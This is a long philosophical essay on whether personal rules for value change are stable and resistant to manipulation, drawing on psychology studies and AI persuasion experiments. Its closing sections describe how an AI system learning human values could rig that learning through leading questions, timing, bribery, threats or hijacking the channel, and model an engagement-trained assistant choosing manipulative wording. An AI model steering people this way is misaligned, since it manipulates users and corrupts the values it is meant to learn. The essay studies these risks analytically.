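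Sebastian Köhler, in *What Is the Problem with Fundamental Moral Error?* (2015), argues that the problem comes back even if expressivists explain only *judgements* about error. If judging that I am mistaken means judging that some improvement would change my mind, then judging that one of my stable beliefs is mistaken means judging that an improvement would remove a belief that no improvement would remove. That looks like a contradiction, yet the worry it was supposed to express, that I may be wrong about something so basic that I would never find out, seems to make sense.

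Blackburn's distinction is still useful for a personal standard, because the altruist can understand her standard in two ways. If it *defines* which changes are legitimate for her, she faces Egan's problem in full, since no change it rules out could be legitimate. If it is her best attempt at a rule for telling good changes from bad ones, she can accept that it may be wrong, just as a doctor can follow a guideline while doubting it. The second reading fits the idea of a safeguard better, but it requires her to say what the standard might be wrong *about*, and a thoroughgoing subjectivist can point to little besides her other attitudes.

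Those other attitudes may be enough for many purposes. Carlsmith points out that if a person endorses a method of reflection and then learns that it would make her give up something she cherishes, she can keep what she cherishes and count the result against the method. Suppose the altruist's standard lets any valid argument change her values, and a philosopher produces one which concludes that strangers don't matter. She is sure it has a false premise but can't find it. She may reasonably decide that her clause about arguments was too permissive.

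But if she amends the standard whenever she dislikes a verdict, it will allow only the changes she already favours. She sometimes has to follow the standard against her values, and sometimes has to revise it in light of them. Several bad verdicts from the same clause are better evidence against it than one, because a single unwelcome verdict may just mean that the clause is working. She can also test the standard on other people's cases. If she would be appalled by a rule that let the man keep his contempt for foreigners, she can check whether her own rule about books would let him keep it.

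Rosati's second condition provides a smaller check. It appeals to what a person would care about in ordinary optimal conditions, so a standard adopted in a rage or during a severe depression lacks authority if she wouldn't stand by it once she had recovered. She can find this kind of mistake by rereading her rules when she is calm and well. Checking that judgement too, and then checking the check, would never end. The condition would do little for the man who despises foreigners, because he despises them even when he is sober, rested and healthy.

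## Whether personal standards stay stable over time

Suppose the altruist rereads her standard every year. One year she may find that she no longer agrees with it, although nobody has tried to change her mind. She may have become a mother, worn herself out at work, or forgotten why a clause mattered to her.

Ashton and Franklin's claim that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences gives her some reassurance. For support, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* cites a philosophical book, Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Like the fast-food example, one from the psychologist Brian Little fits the claim. Little describes an introverted professor who acts extraverted in lectures because he wants to teach well. He keeps this aim even as his manner changes during the day.

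These examples compare a long-held aim with something that changes by the hour. The altruist has cared about strangers for decades, and it is much less obvious that her rule about one-sided books will outlast that concern. Ashton and Franklin also accept that transformative experiences can change meta-preferences. So even if they are right, her standard could hold steady through ten ordinary years and then change when she has a child.

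### Same words, same verdicts

A personal standard can be stable in three ways. The person may keep endorsing the same wording, keep giving the same verdicts on the same cases, or keep the standard when the first-order values it governs change.

Checking whether a standard's wording has changed is the easiest test of its stability but the least informative, because its meaning can change while the words stay the same. The altruist's source clause forbids anyone to change her values for their own profit. At thirty-five, she doesn't think this covers charity fundraisers. At forty-five, after a bitter dispute at a charity, she counts fundraisers' salaries as profit, so the clause now excludes people it used to allow. She may not notice the change, because the wording is still her own.

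Verdicts can vary even within a week. Franklin and colleagues report in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people often settle conflicts between their preferences differently depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how the issue comes up. One changed verdict may therefore not reflect a change in the altruist's standard, and she would have to judge many cases to detect one. An AI system that learned her standard from her answers would have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning what people want also pick up passing states such as temptation.

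A verdict can also change for a good reason while the standard stays the same. Suppose she lets an old friend argue with her about charity, then learns that a company pays him to do it. She will now refuse his influence under a clause that was always in her standard. Strohmaier and Messerli similarly distinguish preferences that change because a person learns something about the world from preferences that change fundamentally. A fair test of whether her standard is stable would therefore keep the facts of each case the same.

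It should also count filled gaps separately. If the altruist's standard didn't mention chatbots and she adds a clause about them, she hasn't reversed anything in it. Strohmaier and Messerli, however, treat forming a preference between previously unranked options as a preference change.

The third kind of stability matters most for a safeguard, but she can't observe it while her values stay the same. If she cares about strangers as much at forty as she did at thirty-five, the wording and verdicts of her rule may have stayed the same only because her altruism still supports it. She can't find out whether the rule would last without that support unless her altruism weakens.

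### When the standard moves in step with the values

In *Preference Pollution*, the economist David George (2001) argues that markets shape tastes badly because they ignore people's preferences about their own preferences, and that this is a market failure by economists' own definition of efficiency. His subjects include gambling and consumer credit. In *Unpreferred Preferences*, George (2001) links the problem to the lack of recognised property rights in a person's preferences. A casino, for example, doesn't have to compensate a man for giving him a craving he would rather not have. He concludes that markets change preferences for the worse too often and for the better too seldom, as judged by the person who has them.

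George's argument works only if that person can still judge the change. A man who gambles more than he used to, and wishes he didn't, can say that the casino has changed him for the worse. If his wish had changed along with his gambling, he would have no complaint, however much the casino had altered him. Second-order preferences can therefore change, but the argument fails if they move in step with first-order ones.

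In a simple model, a person's dissatisfaction with a change in her values depends on how much her standards change too. Suppose an altruist's concern for strangers, *c*, and the level of concern she wants to have, *w*, both start at 90 out of 100. Over ten years of fatigue and distraction, *c* falls to 50. If *w* falls by a fraction *k* of the fall in *c*, then *w* = 90 − 40*k*, and her dissatisfaction, measured by *w* − *c*, is 40(1 − *k*).

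| *k* | Concern she has | Concern she wants | Difference | How she sees the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 40 | She has let herself slip badly |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 20 | She would like to care somewhat more |
| 0.9 | 50 | 54 | 4 | She is slightly uneasy |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | She is content |

George's condition fails completely only when *k* is 1. She would then be just as content if her concern had fallen to 5 or risen to 100, because her standard would endorse whatever level of concern she had. She would learn nothing from consulting it beyond what she already values. At 0.9 the condition still gives her little help, because few people would change their lives over four points.

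Such a standard could still stop her from opening the novel while she is an altruist. But it becomes useless once her values have changed anyway, perhaps through tiredness or another cause it doesn't cover, because she will see nothing to correct.

Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues' example, is an extreme case of unstable standards. In his natural state, he never wants to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer. Once he is a believer, he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. He holds each view firmly, but switches between them whenever his tastes change.

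People's attitudes don't have to be this closely linked. Voorhoeve describes two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes equally, but only one would happily exchange his taste for fine food for a taste for music, given enough chances to enjoy music. They have the same tastes but different preferences about those tastes. Voorhoeve also describes two hedonists who agree that the best life is the one with the most pleasure, although one enjoys music and the other food. If the food lover lost his palate and came to love music, he could keep his view about which preferences are worth having.

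But the altruist's concern for strangers is a commitment, and on Voorhoeve's view a commitment includes the wish to keep it. If so, her wish to remain an altruist may fade along with her altruism, which would make *k* close to 1 for the values she most wants to protect. However, people who have fallen out of love sometimes wish they hadn't, so the wish can outlast the commitment.

Some of her clauses also seem more likely to last than others. Her direction clause lets her care more about strangers but not less, which has little appeal for an egoist. Her source clause has a better chance of lasting, because an egoist has her own reasons to stop companies from changing her mind for profit. In general, a clause is more likely to outlast her altruism if she has a reason for it that doesn't depend on altruism.

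### What long-term studies have measured

Psychologists have followed people's first-order values over long periods. In *Consistency of the Adult Personality* (1955), E. Lowell Kelly retested people he had first studied in the 1930s, when they were engaged. After nearly twenty years, their scores for broad values, such as religious and economic ones, correlated at about 0.5 with their original scores. For attitudes to particular matters, such as housekeeping, the correlation was only about 0.1. The more general attitudes lasted better, which gives Ashton and Franklin some indirect support. But the broad values Kelly measured were still first-order, and nobody asked the couples how they wanted their values to change.

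Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016). Participants largely kept their positions relative to one another in how much priority they gave each value. Kelly's correlations also measure relative position, a measure that can miss a change everyone shares. If all the participants came to care less about strangers by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, but the altruist among them would still have lost some of the concern she wanted to keep.

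*The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (Bardi et al., 2009) examined how a person's values change together, in studies spanning three months to two years. When a value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting values to fall. People who had been through greater life changes also showed more value change. If attitudes about value change are connected to values in the same way, they will tend to shift too, which would be a problem for George's condition. The studies did not test this, because their questionnaires measured only values.

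People may also expect too little change in themselves. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). Some reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers could then compare, for example, thirty-year-olds' predictions with forty-year-olds' reports, since both covered the years from thirty to forty. People tended to report more change than those ten years younger predicted. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

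It is less clear that this is an illusion. The reports rely on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this for personality with a survey that tested the same Americans about ten years apart, but that check did not cover values. *Is There an "End of History Illusion" for Life Satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) found no sign of the effect in a long-running survey, though the original researchers disputed its conclusion. Predicting little change can also be sensible. If the altruist thinks she is equally likely to become more or less traditional, her best single guess is that she will stay as she is, even if she is sure she will change.

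The finding matters mostly for how people write their standards. Someone who underestimates how much she will change may write standards that suit only her present self and leave out any way of amending them, as the altruist did. These experiments did not address whether the standards themselves would change.

Advance directives resemble personal standards more closely, because they too are rules for a situation the person hasn't reached. In them, people state which medical treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about such treatments more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with suitable data, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than older adults without a serious illness, and preferences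 for refusing a treatment tended to be more stable than preferences for having it.

Seventy per cent agreement between people's first and second answers is hard to interpret without knowing how evenly the answers were divided. Suppose 80 per cent of a group refuse a treatment each time they are asked, and each person's second answer is unrelated to their first. The chance that a person refuses twice is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that they accept twice is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So 68 per cent would give the same answer both times by chance, almost as many as the 70 per cent observed.

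People may also not realise they have changed their minds. Stefanie Sharman and colleagues interviewed older adults twice, a year apart, for *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions* (2008). Many whose wishes had changed believed they had always held the new ones. So if the altruist relies on memory to check whether her standard has changed, it may seem more stable than it is. She should write down her verdicts on particular cases as well as her rules, and compare the records over time.

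The research on directives comes closest to showing whether verdicts last, but it provides little evidence about whether they outlast a change in values, and it concerns medical treatments, not influences. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same twenty influences to several hundred people twice, at least a year apart, and asking each time which ones may legitimately change their values. They would also measure the values themselves both times. If the verdicts of people whose values had changed a great deal shifted no more than other people's, that would be good evidence that standards can survive a change in values. None of the studies described here measured preference-change preferences.

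### Telling revision from breakdown

Some events are likely to change a person's standard along with her values. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018), in *Value Change in Men and Women Entering Parenthood*, found that new mothers gave more priority to conservation values, which include security, conformity and tradition. A woman who has changed in this way may well want a stricter standard. She might, for example, drop a clause that let her try any way of life for three months, provided she could leave it.

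Religious conversion can change whom a person trusts. A convert might start letting scripture and her priest change her values, and stop letting her argumentative friends do so. In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Raymond Paloutzian and colleagues (1999) reviewed research on converts and concluded that conversion has little effect on basic personality traits but can profoundly change people's goals, attitudes and sense of identity. A personal standard consists of attitudes, so conversion can change it.

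A change of this kind does not always mean that the safeguard has failed. The person may be revising a rule because she has learned something that bears on it. The change is a breakdown if she loses the rule, or the ability to apply it, and nothing she has learned explains the loss.

George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, suggests one way to tell a breakdown from a revision. He discusses economic models that divide a person into a present self and a future self whose freedom the present self restricts. He argues that these models help to justify the restriction only when the future self's ability to act rationally is clearly compromised, and that they do little to justify it when anyone would have to call the future self's actions rational. By this test, a delirious patient who rejects her standard has suffered a breakdown, whereas the mother who amends her pace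 clause has revised hers.

The test can fail when illness changes a person's values but leaves her reasoning intact. For *Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa* (2006), Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young patients. The patients generally did well on a standard assessment of the ability to understand and reason about treatment, but some thought being thin mattered more than the risk of death. If one of these patients rewrote her standard to exclude the influence of doctors and parents, she could probably give a coherent reason for every clause.

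George recommends metapreferences as a better approach to inner conflict, and they help a patient who wishes that thinness mattered less to her. She can reject her desire to be thin without anyone having to show that she is irrational. But if she has come to approve of that desire, her metapreferences have changed along with it and give her no reason to object.

Other signs can help. The mother can still state her old pace clause and explain why she wrote it. She can also say what she hadn't understood then, that a love she could never undo might be welcome. Her amendment is also narrow, since she makes an exception for her child and would still apply the clause to a cult. If after a year of exhaustion she no longer cares about any of her rules and can't say why, that looks like a breakdown. These signs aren't conclusive, because an altruist converted by the novel could also explain her old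 rule about books and what she now thinks is wrong with it.

Asking other people may not settle the matter, because their view of the result can affect their answer. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that participants were more likely to think someone's behaviour reflected their true self, meaning who they are deep down, when the participants considered the behaviour morally good. In a second study, participants' own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be. In a third, the pattern held whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling.

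Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character contributed more than memory loss to relatives' sense that the patient was no longer the same person.

These studies were about other people's identity, not rules for value change. But if people judge changes to a standard the same way, the altruist's old charity friends may call her loss of altruism a breakdown even if she has thought it through carefully, and she may call it a revision just because she now likes the result.

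She could reduce this bias by telling a friend how the change came about without revealing which clause she dropped or what she now values. She could describe what she was doing that year, how well she slept, whom she talked to and what she learned. If she was sleeping four hours a night and can't name anything she learned, she has a reason to distrust the new standard, whatever it contains.

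## How influence gets past an unchanged standard

The altruist's standard can fail to protect her even if it never changes. She applies each clause to one influence at a time, as she understands that influence. If she misjudges an influence, or if someone else chooses which influences reach her, she can follow all her rules and still end up with values she would have refused to adopt.

### Guarding against the wrong influence

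When the altruist wrote a clause that allows argument and experience but forbids drugs, she was guessing which kinds of influence are dangerous. Wilson, Houston and Meyers studied such guesses in *Choose Your Poison* (1998), an experiment in which participants chose which kind of persuasion to be exposed to. People tended to be warier of subliminal messages, which appear too briefly to be seen consciously, than of ordinary advertisements, but the ordinary advertisements changed their attitudes more. Their beliefs about how minds work had led them to accept the stronger influence to avoid the weaker one.

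The fear of subliminal messages goes back to the market researcher James Vicary, who claimed in the 1950s to have used them to increase sales at a cinema. The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge reports that Vicary later admitted his findings were fraudulent, and that more recent studies failed to show that subliminal advertising changes attitudes. It also describes experiments by Mandy Hütter, Steven Sweldens and colleagues in which people seemed to learn from images in full view without being aware that they were learning.

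Subliminal messages may still have some effect. In an experiment reported in The Psychologist, Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues showed students the name of a soft drink for 17 milliseconds. Thirsty students were then more likely to pick that drink over another in a hypothetical choice, unless the researchers had warned them about the message. But this is a much smaller effect than changing what someone cares about. The altruist loses nothing by banning subliminal messages, but she should worry more about the advertisements she sees on her way to work, which her standard allows as experience.

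### What it takes to correct an influence

An unwelcome influence does less harm if a person can correct for it afterwards. Wilson and Brekke (1994) argue in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* that to do this, she must notice the influence, want to correct for it, know which way and how far it pushed her, and be able to adjust her response.

Suppose the altruist spends an evening with a witty host who treats concern for strangers as naive. He gives no arguments, but his charm alone lowers her concern from 90 to 80 out of 100. She can fail to get back to 90 in several ways:

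- She doesn't notice that his charm affected her, or she notices and doesn't mind. She stays at 80.
- She thinks his charm cost her only 4 points. She corrects to 84.
- She thinks it cost her 15 points. She corrects to 95 and now cares more than she did before dinner.
- She knows it cost her exactly 10 points, but she can't make herself feel differently. She says 90 and still cares at 80.

The last failure is especially likely with values. A teacher who realises that neat handwriting has inflated a mark can lower it, but the altruist can't restore her concern for strangers just by deciding to. It is also difficult for her to judge the size of the effect, because she would have to know how much she would care if she had stayed at home.

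Warnings and reminders have had mixed results. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke review studies that drew people's attention to a potential bias and find "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects". In some studies awareness removed the bias, and in others people corrected too little. This is roughly what we would expect if warnings help people notice an influence but people still have to guess its size.

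### Five arguments out of twenty

Now suppose the altruist notices every influence and admits only sound arguments. She is deciding whether to leave her savings to strangers or to her family. Each side has ten sound arguments. The weakest would move her 1 point towards that side, the next 2, and so on up to 10. Points towards strangers are positive and points towards her family are negative. If she heard all twenty arguments, the 55 points on each side would cancel out and she would end at 0, where she started.

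She has time for only five, so she asks a helper to choose them.

| The helper's selection | Where she ends |
|---|---|
| The five strongest for strangers | 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = +40 |
| The five strongest for her family | −40 |
| The three strongest for her family and the two weakest for strangers | −27 + 3 = −24 |
| The two strongest on each side, then the third strongest for her family | −8 |

The third selection is the most worrying because it looks balanced. She hears both sides, and every argument is sound, but she still moves more than half as far as she would if the helper had ignored one side. The fourth shows how hard it is to be fair. A helper who picks the two strongest arguments on each side has one place left, and any argument he puts there will move her toward one side.

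The helper also chooses the order. Suppose she gives an argument its full weight unless it goes against the view she is leaning towards, in which case she gives it half. He selects two arguments for strangers, worth 8 and 6, and three for her family, worth 7, 5 and 4. At full weight they would leave her at −2 in any order. But if she hears the arguments for strangers first, her position goes

0 → 8 → 14 → 10.5 → 8 → 6

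and if she hears the arguments for her family first, it goes

0 → −7 → −12 → −16 → −12 → −9.

The same five arguments lead her to favour either strangers or her family, depending on their order. A helper who knows how she reacts can choose among the 1,860,480 ways to pick and order five arguments out of twenty.

The helper's choice of arguments matters even though each one gave the altruist a real reason, because she would not have reached the same view if she had heard the other fifteen. Courts let lawyers argue selectively because the other side has a lawyer too, but she has only one helper.

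She could partly protect herself by considering how the helper selected his arguments. If she knows that he wants her to favour her family, she learns almost nothing from his finding five arguments for it, since he could always have found five. She would need to ask whether they are better than the best five she would expect on the other side, which requires knowing what he wants and roughly what he left out. Her source clause covers people who seek profit or hide their aims, so it would exclude a dishonest helper if she found him out, but not a sincere one who finds the arguments for family more convincing and passes on the ones he likes.

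Search engines make selections of this kind all the time. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite a 2015 report that biased search results shifted people's opinions and voting preferences without their knowledge, by up to 80 per cent in some demographic groups. Their own experiments, with 1,736 Americans, tested the influence of a single answer shown above the search results or spoken by a digital assistant. They asked about two candidates for prime minister of Australia so that participants would start out undecided. Voters who know almost nothing about two foreign politicians are about as easy to sway as anyone can be, whereas the altruist has cared about strangers for decades. She would be easier to sway on questions she has never considered, such as how much to care about insects.

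### Pressure that passes for evidence

A person can also keep to her standard but put an influence in the wrong category. Suppose a colleague truthfully tells the altruist that everyone she respects at the office has stopped giving to charities abroad. This is evidence, since they may know something about those charities, but it is also pressure, because she would now be the odd one out. If her standard lets her be moved by evidence but not by pressure, she can't apply it until she knows which of the two is moving her.

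She could imagine learning the same fact about equally well-informed people she will never meet. If that would not change how much she gives, the remark probably influenced her through pressure. But this check relies on her ability to predict her own reactions, and *Choose Your Poison* is a reason to doubt that ability.

Carlsmith and the researcher Carl Shulman discussed a test that relies less on introspection, which is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. This test detects some kinds of pressure. For example, if the altruist would have copied her colleagues whatever they had done, their example is a doubtful source of values. But the test misses cases like the novel, where an idea takes over a person's mind only because of its content.

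Selective argument shows another gap. Each of the helper's five arguments moves the altruist because of its content, so each one passes. But the helper fails, because the same method could have led her to the opposite view. The verdict depends on whether the altruist tests the arguments or the person choosing them. Testing the person seems right here, but a good teacher would fail the same test, since she could also lead a class to either conclusion by choosing what it reads. Unlike the helper, the teacher wouldn't do this, but the altruist can't learn that from the reading list.

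The meaning of "content" is also unclear. One could keep a persuader's method and change the conclusion, or keep the conclusion and replace true claims with false ones. Both change the content, but an influence might still work after one change and not the other.

### What a changed answer can mean

Much of the recent evidence on these routes comes from experiments with AI systems, but most of these experiments measure people's views on facts or policies, and people can change those views without changing their values.

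Suppose the altruist judges foreign aid by multiplying how much she values helping strangers (8) by her estimate of the chance that the aid reaches them (0.6), which gives 4.8. She thinks spending the money at home would be worth 4, so she supports aid. If someone persuades her that the chance is only 0.4, aid scores 3.2 and she turns against it. If she keeps her estimate at 0.6 but comes to value helping strangers at only 5, aid scores 3 and she also turns against it. A survey that asked only whether she supports aid would record the same change in both cases.

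A researcher could tell the cases apart by asking what she would support *if* the chance were 0.6. If only her belief has changed, she will still choose aid.

The difference matters because a personal standard covers only changes in values. A false report that aid never arrives could stop the altruist from giving while her concern for strangers stayed at 8, and no clause of her standard would apply. The false belief may also change her values later. After ten years of thinking she can do nothing for strangers abroad, she may care about them less, and it will be hard to identify the influence her standard should have stopped.

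### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with an ordinary online worker moved them 4.7 points towards the persuader's position. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points, elite competitive debaters 8.3, and AI systems about 13. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

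The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words a reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising with a coaching tool. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. But this is a correlation between group averages, and the restriction also changed the length and pace of messages, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

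At 37 claims in 14 minutes, the altruist would meet a new claim roughly every 23 seconds. She could not check arguments at that speed, so a rule that admits only sound ones would be no use to her. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion, so persuasion depended on the AI making many claims but apparently not on whether they were true.

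When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This gives some support to the altruist's pace clause, under which a change counts only once it has lasted a year. The clause would protect her less from a chatbot she talked to every evening if each conversation renewed the effect of the last, which the experiment didn't test.

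It didn't test values either. An AI that supplies dozens of facts about a policy may change what people expect the policy to do without changing the values they judge it by. Another experiment measured an action, but its result is ambiguous in the same way. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a chat on another topic, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve. Someone who already cared about children may give more after learning that donations work, even if they care no more than before. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

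### When warnings help

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether warning people that an AI is politically biased makes it less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that a government's budget works like a household's. Participants discussed the view with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' position. Without a warning, their agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of the head of OpenAI, its maker, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning removed 28 per cent of the effect. Warned participants also wrote more and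 argued back more.

The warning gave people a reason to notice an influence and to want to resist it, but no way of knowing how much to resist. Many of them discounted arguments that most economists would call correct. A general suspicion of a source would therefore leave the altruist open to much of its influence, and would also lead her to resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

Warnings seem to have even less effect when an influence doesn't look like persuasion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

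*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes later research in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on important social issues. According to Scientific American, participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or that their views had changed. The researchers warned some participants beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the effect.

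The two experiments with warnings may have differed because people talking to a chatbot have an opponent whose claims they can see and reply to. People who accept half a sentence from a writing assistant see the result as their own work, and may not think to argue with it. This is a guess, since the studies also used different topics and warnings. But it fits the altruist's difficulty. She would probably classify a writing assistant with her spelling checker, so she would never think to apply a rule about persuasion.

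These studies come somewhat closer to measuring values than a question about government budgets does. A person's view on whether social media is good for society depends partly on their idea of a good society and partly on what they believe social media does to teenagers, and the surveys don't show which of these changed.

### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

In all these experiments, someone set out to persuade people, but in ordinary use people often ask a chatbot what to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm from this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations.

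Sharma and colleagues distinguish three ways a conversation with a chatbot can lead someone astray. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The chatbot might distort her belief by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her into the view that economic needs come first, although that isn't what she values. Or it might distort her action by writing a letter for her that doesn't express her view.

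A value judgement can be distorted in this sense without any change in the value itself. The woman may care about forests as much as ever and still reach a verdict that doesn't reflect it. Her standard wouldn't apply here, because it covers changes in her values and not mistakes in applying them. But if she keeps making such judgements, she may eventually come to hold the values they express.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, they looked for users who let Claude decide moral questions for them. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong. Claude called the partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave them, and the users seldom disagreed. Severe potential for distortion was rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and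 one in 1,000 conversations.

Such conversations could easily satisfy the altruist's standard. Suppose she asks a chatbot every night whether her sister is taking advantage of her. Nobody is hiding an aim, she takes no drug, and she hears reasons she asked for. Over a year, she might come to treat every favour as a debt without ever deciding to.

The researchers found no case in the 1.5 million conversations where a value judgement had clearly been distorted. But they could detect a distortion only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation, so they would have missed people who felt regret a month later or not at all.

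Users' ratings need interpreting with the same care. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distorting value judgements received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which such a distortion had apparently happened received a much lower share. This may not mean that people dislike having their value judgements distorted, because the signs researchers used to identify these distortions often included expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well.

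The ratings for distorted beliefs suggest that this measure may miss value changes that users welcome. Users gave better-than-average ratings to conversations in which they had taken on false beliefs, and most of the users whose cases the researchers describe still held those beliefs. A user whose values had shifted in the same way, and who was pleased with the result, would have had no regret to express, and her positive rating would have looked the same as any other satisfied user's.

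## How the standard itself can be manipulated

A recommender system that never changes a user's tastes against her wishes could still change those wishes, as Ashton and Franklin concede in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Once the system has altered what she wants her tastes to be, it can alter the tastes too without violating her standard. They say it is unknown how easy this would be.

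Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people's standards for value change are easier to manipulate than their values, by trying equally hard to change both. The indirect evidence suggests that the standards are about as open to manipulation as the values. A newly written standard is probably easier to manipulate than a value someone has lived by for decades. Manipulators also gain more by changing a standard, because it can protect many values at once. If one of the altruist's rules stops a company from changing ten of her tastes, the company can persuade her to drop that rule and then try to change all ten.

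She could reply that her standard should also govern changes to itself. Her source clause forbids anyone to change her *values* for their own profit, but she never considered whether it covers a company that changes her *rules* for profit. If she extends the clause to her rules, a company that talks her out of the clause for profit violates it. But the extension helps only while she still holds the clause and can see what the company is doing. A manipulator can get around it by influencing how she drafts, interprets or amends her standard, or by changing the faculties she uses to review it.

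### Steering the first draft

While a person is drafting her standard, she has no rules yet to protect her. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers AI systems that learn their values by asking people questions. Such a system already has some values while it learns others, so it can have a reason to prefer certain answers. Armstrong notes that it could get them by choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, using ambiguous words or asking leading questions. A system that generalises from simple cases could also choose the trolley case that leads to the values it prefers. More crudely, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

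Most of these methods would work in an interview about a personal standard. Without saying anything false, an interviewer can try to steer the altruist toward a strict rule about books by starting with the novel that turns readers into egoists, or toward a lax rule by starting with a book that changed her life for the better.

Suppose an AI assistant can word its question in two ways. "What should never be allowed to change what you care about?" produces a strict standard 80 per cent of the time. "How open are you to seeing things differently?" produces one only 30 per cent of the time. The assistant's training rewards it for the time people spend with it, within the limits of their standards. It earns 10 points under a lax standard and 2 under a strict one, so its expected scores are:

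- First wording: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6
- Second wording: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6

The assistant will learn to use the second wording, even if nobody designed it to manipulate anyone and it obeys every standard it records. It would do so even if the second question annoyed people and reduced its score by 3 points whatever they answered, because its expected score from asking that question would still be 4.6 points. Yet under either standard, it would have scored higher by getting the same answer with the first question.

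### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. They call a learning process riggable if the learner can shift the expected result by its own choice of actions. For the assistant, the process is unriggable if the sum

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | π) × *P*(strict | *h*)

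is the same for every policy π (here, a plan for what to ask), starting from any point in the conversation. Each *h* is a complete conversation that could follow. With the two wordings above, the sum is 0.8 or 0.3, so the process is riggable.

A stronger property is for the learning process to be uninfluenceable, meaning that its result depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't affect. The learner's questions then only help it discover those facts. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is worth 10 points to the child, and medicine is worth 1.

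- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.
- If the parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Either parent will reveal the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say, the process is unriggable but can still be influenced. Asking either parent gives a 50 per cent chance of "banker", but when they would disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

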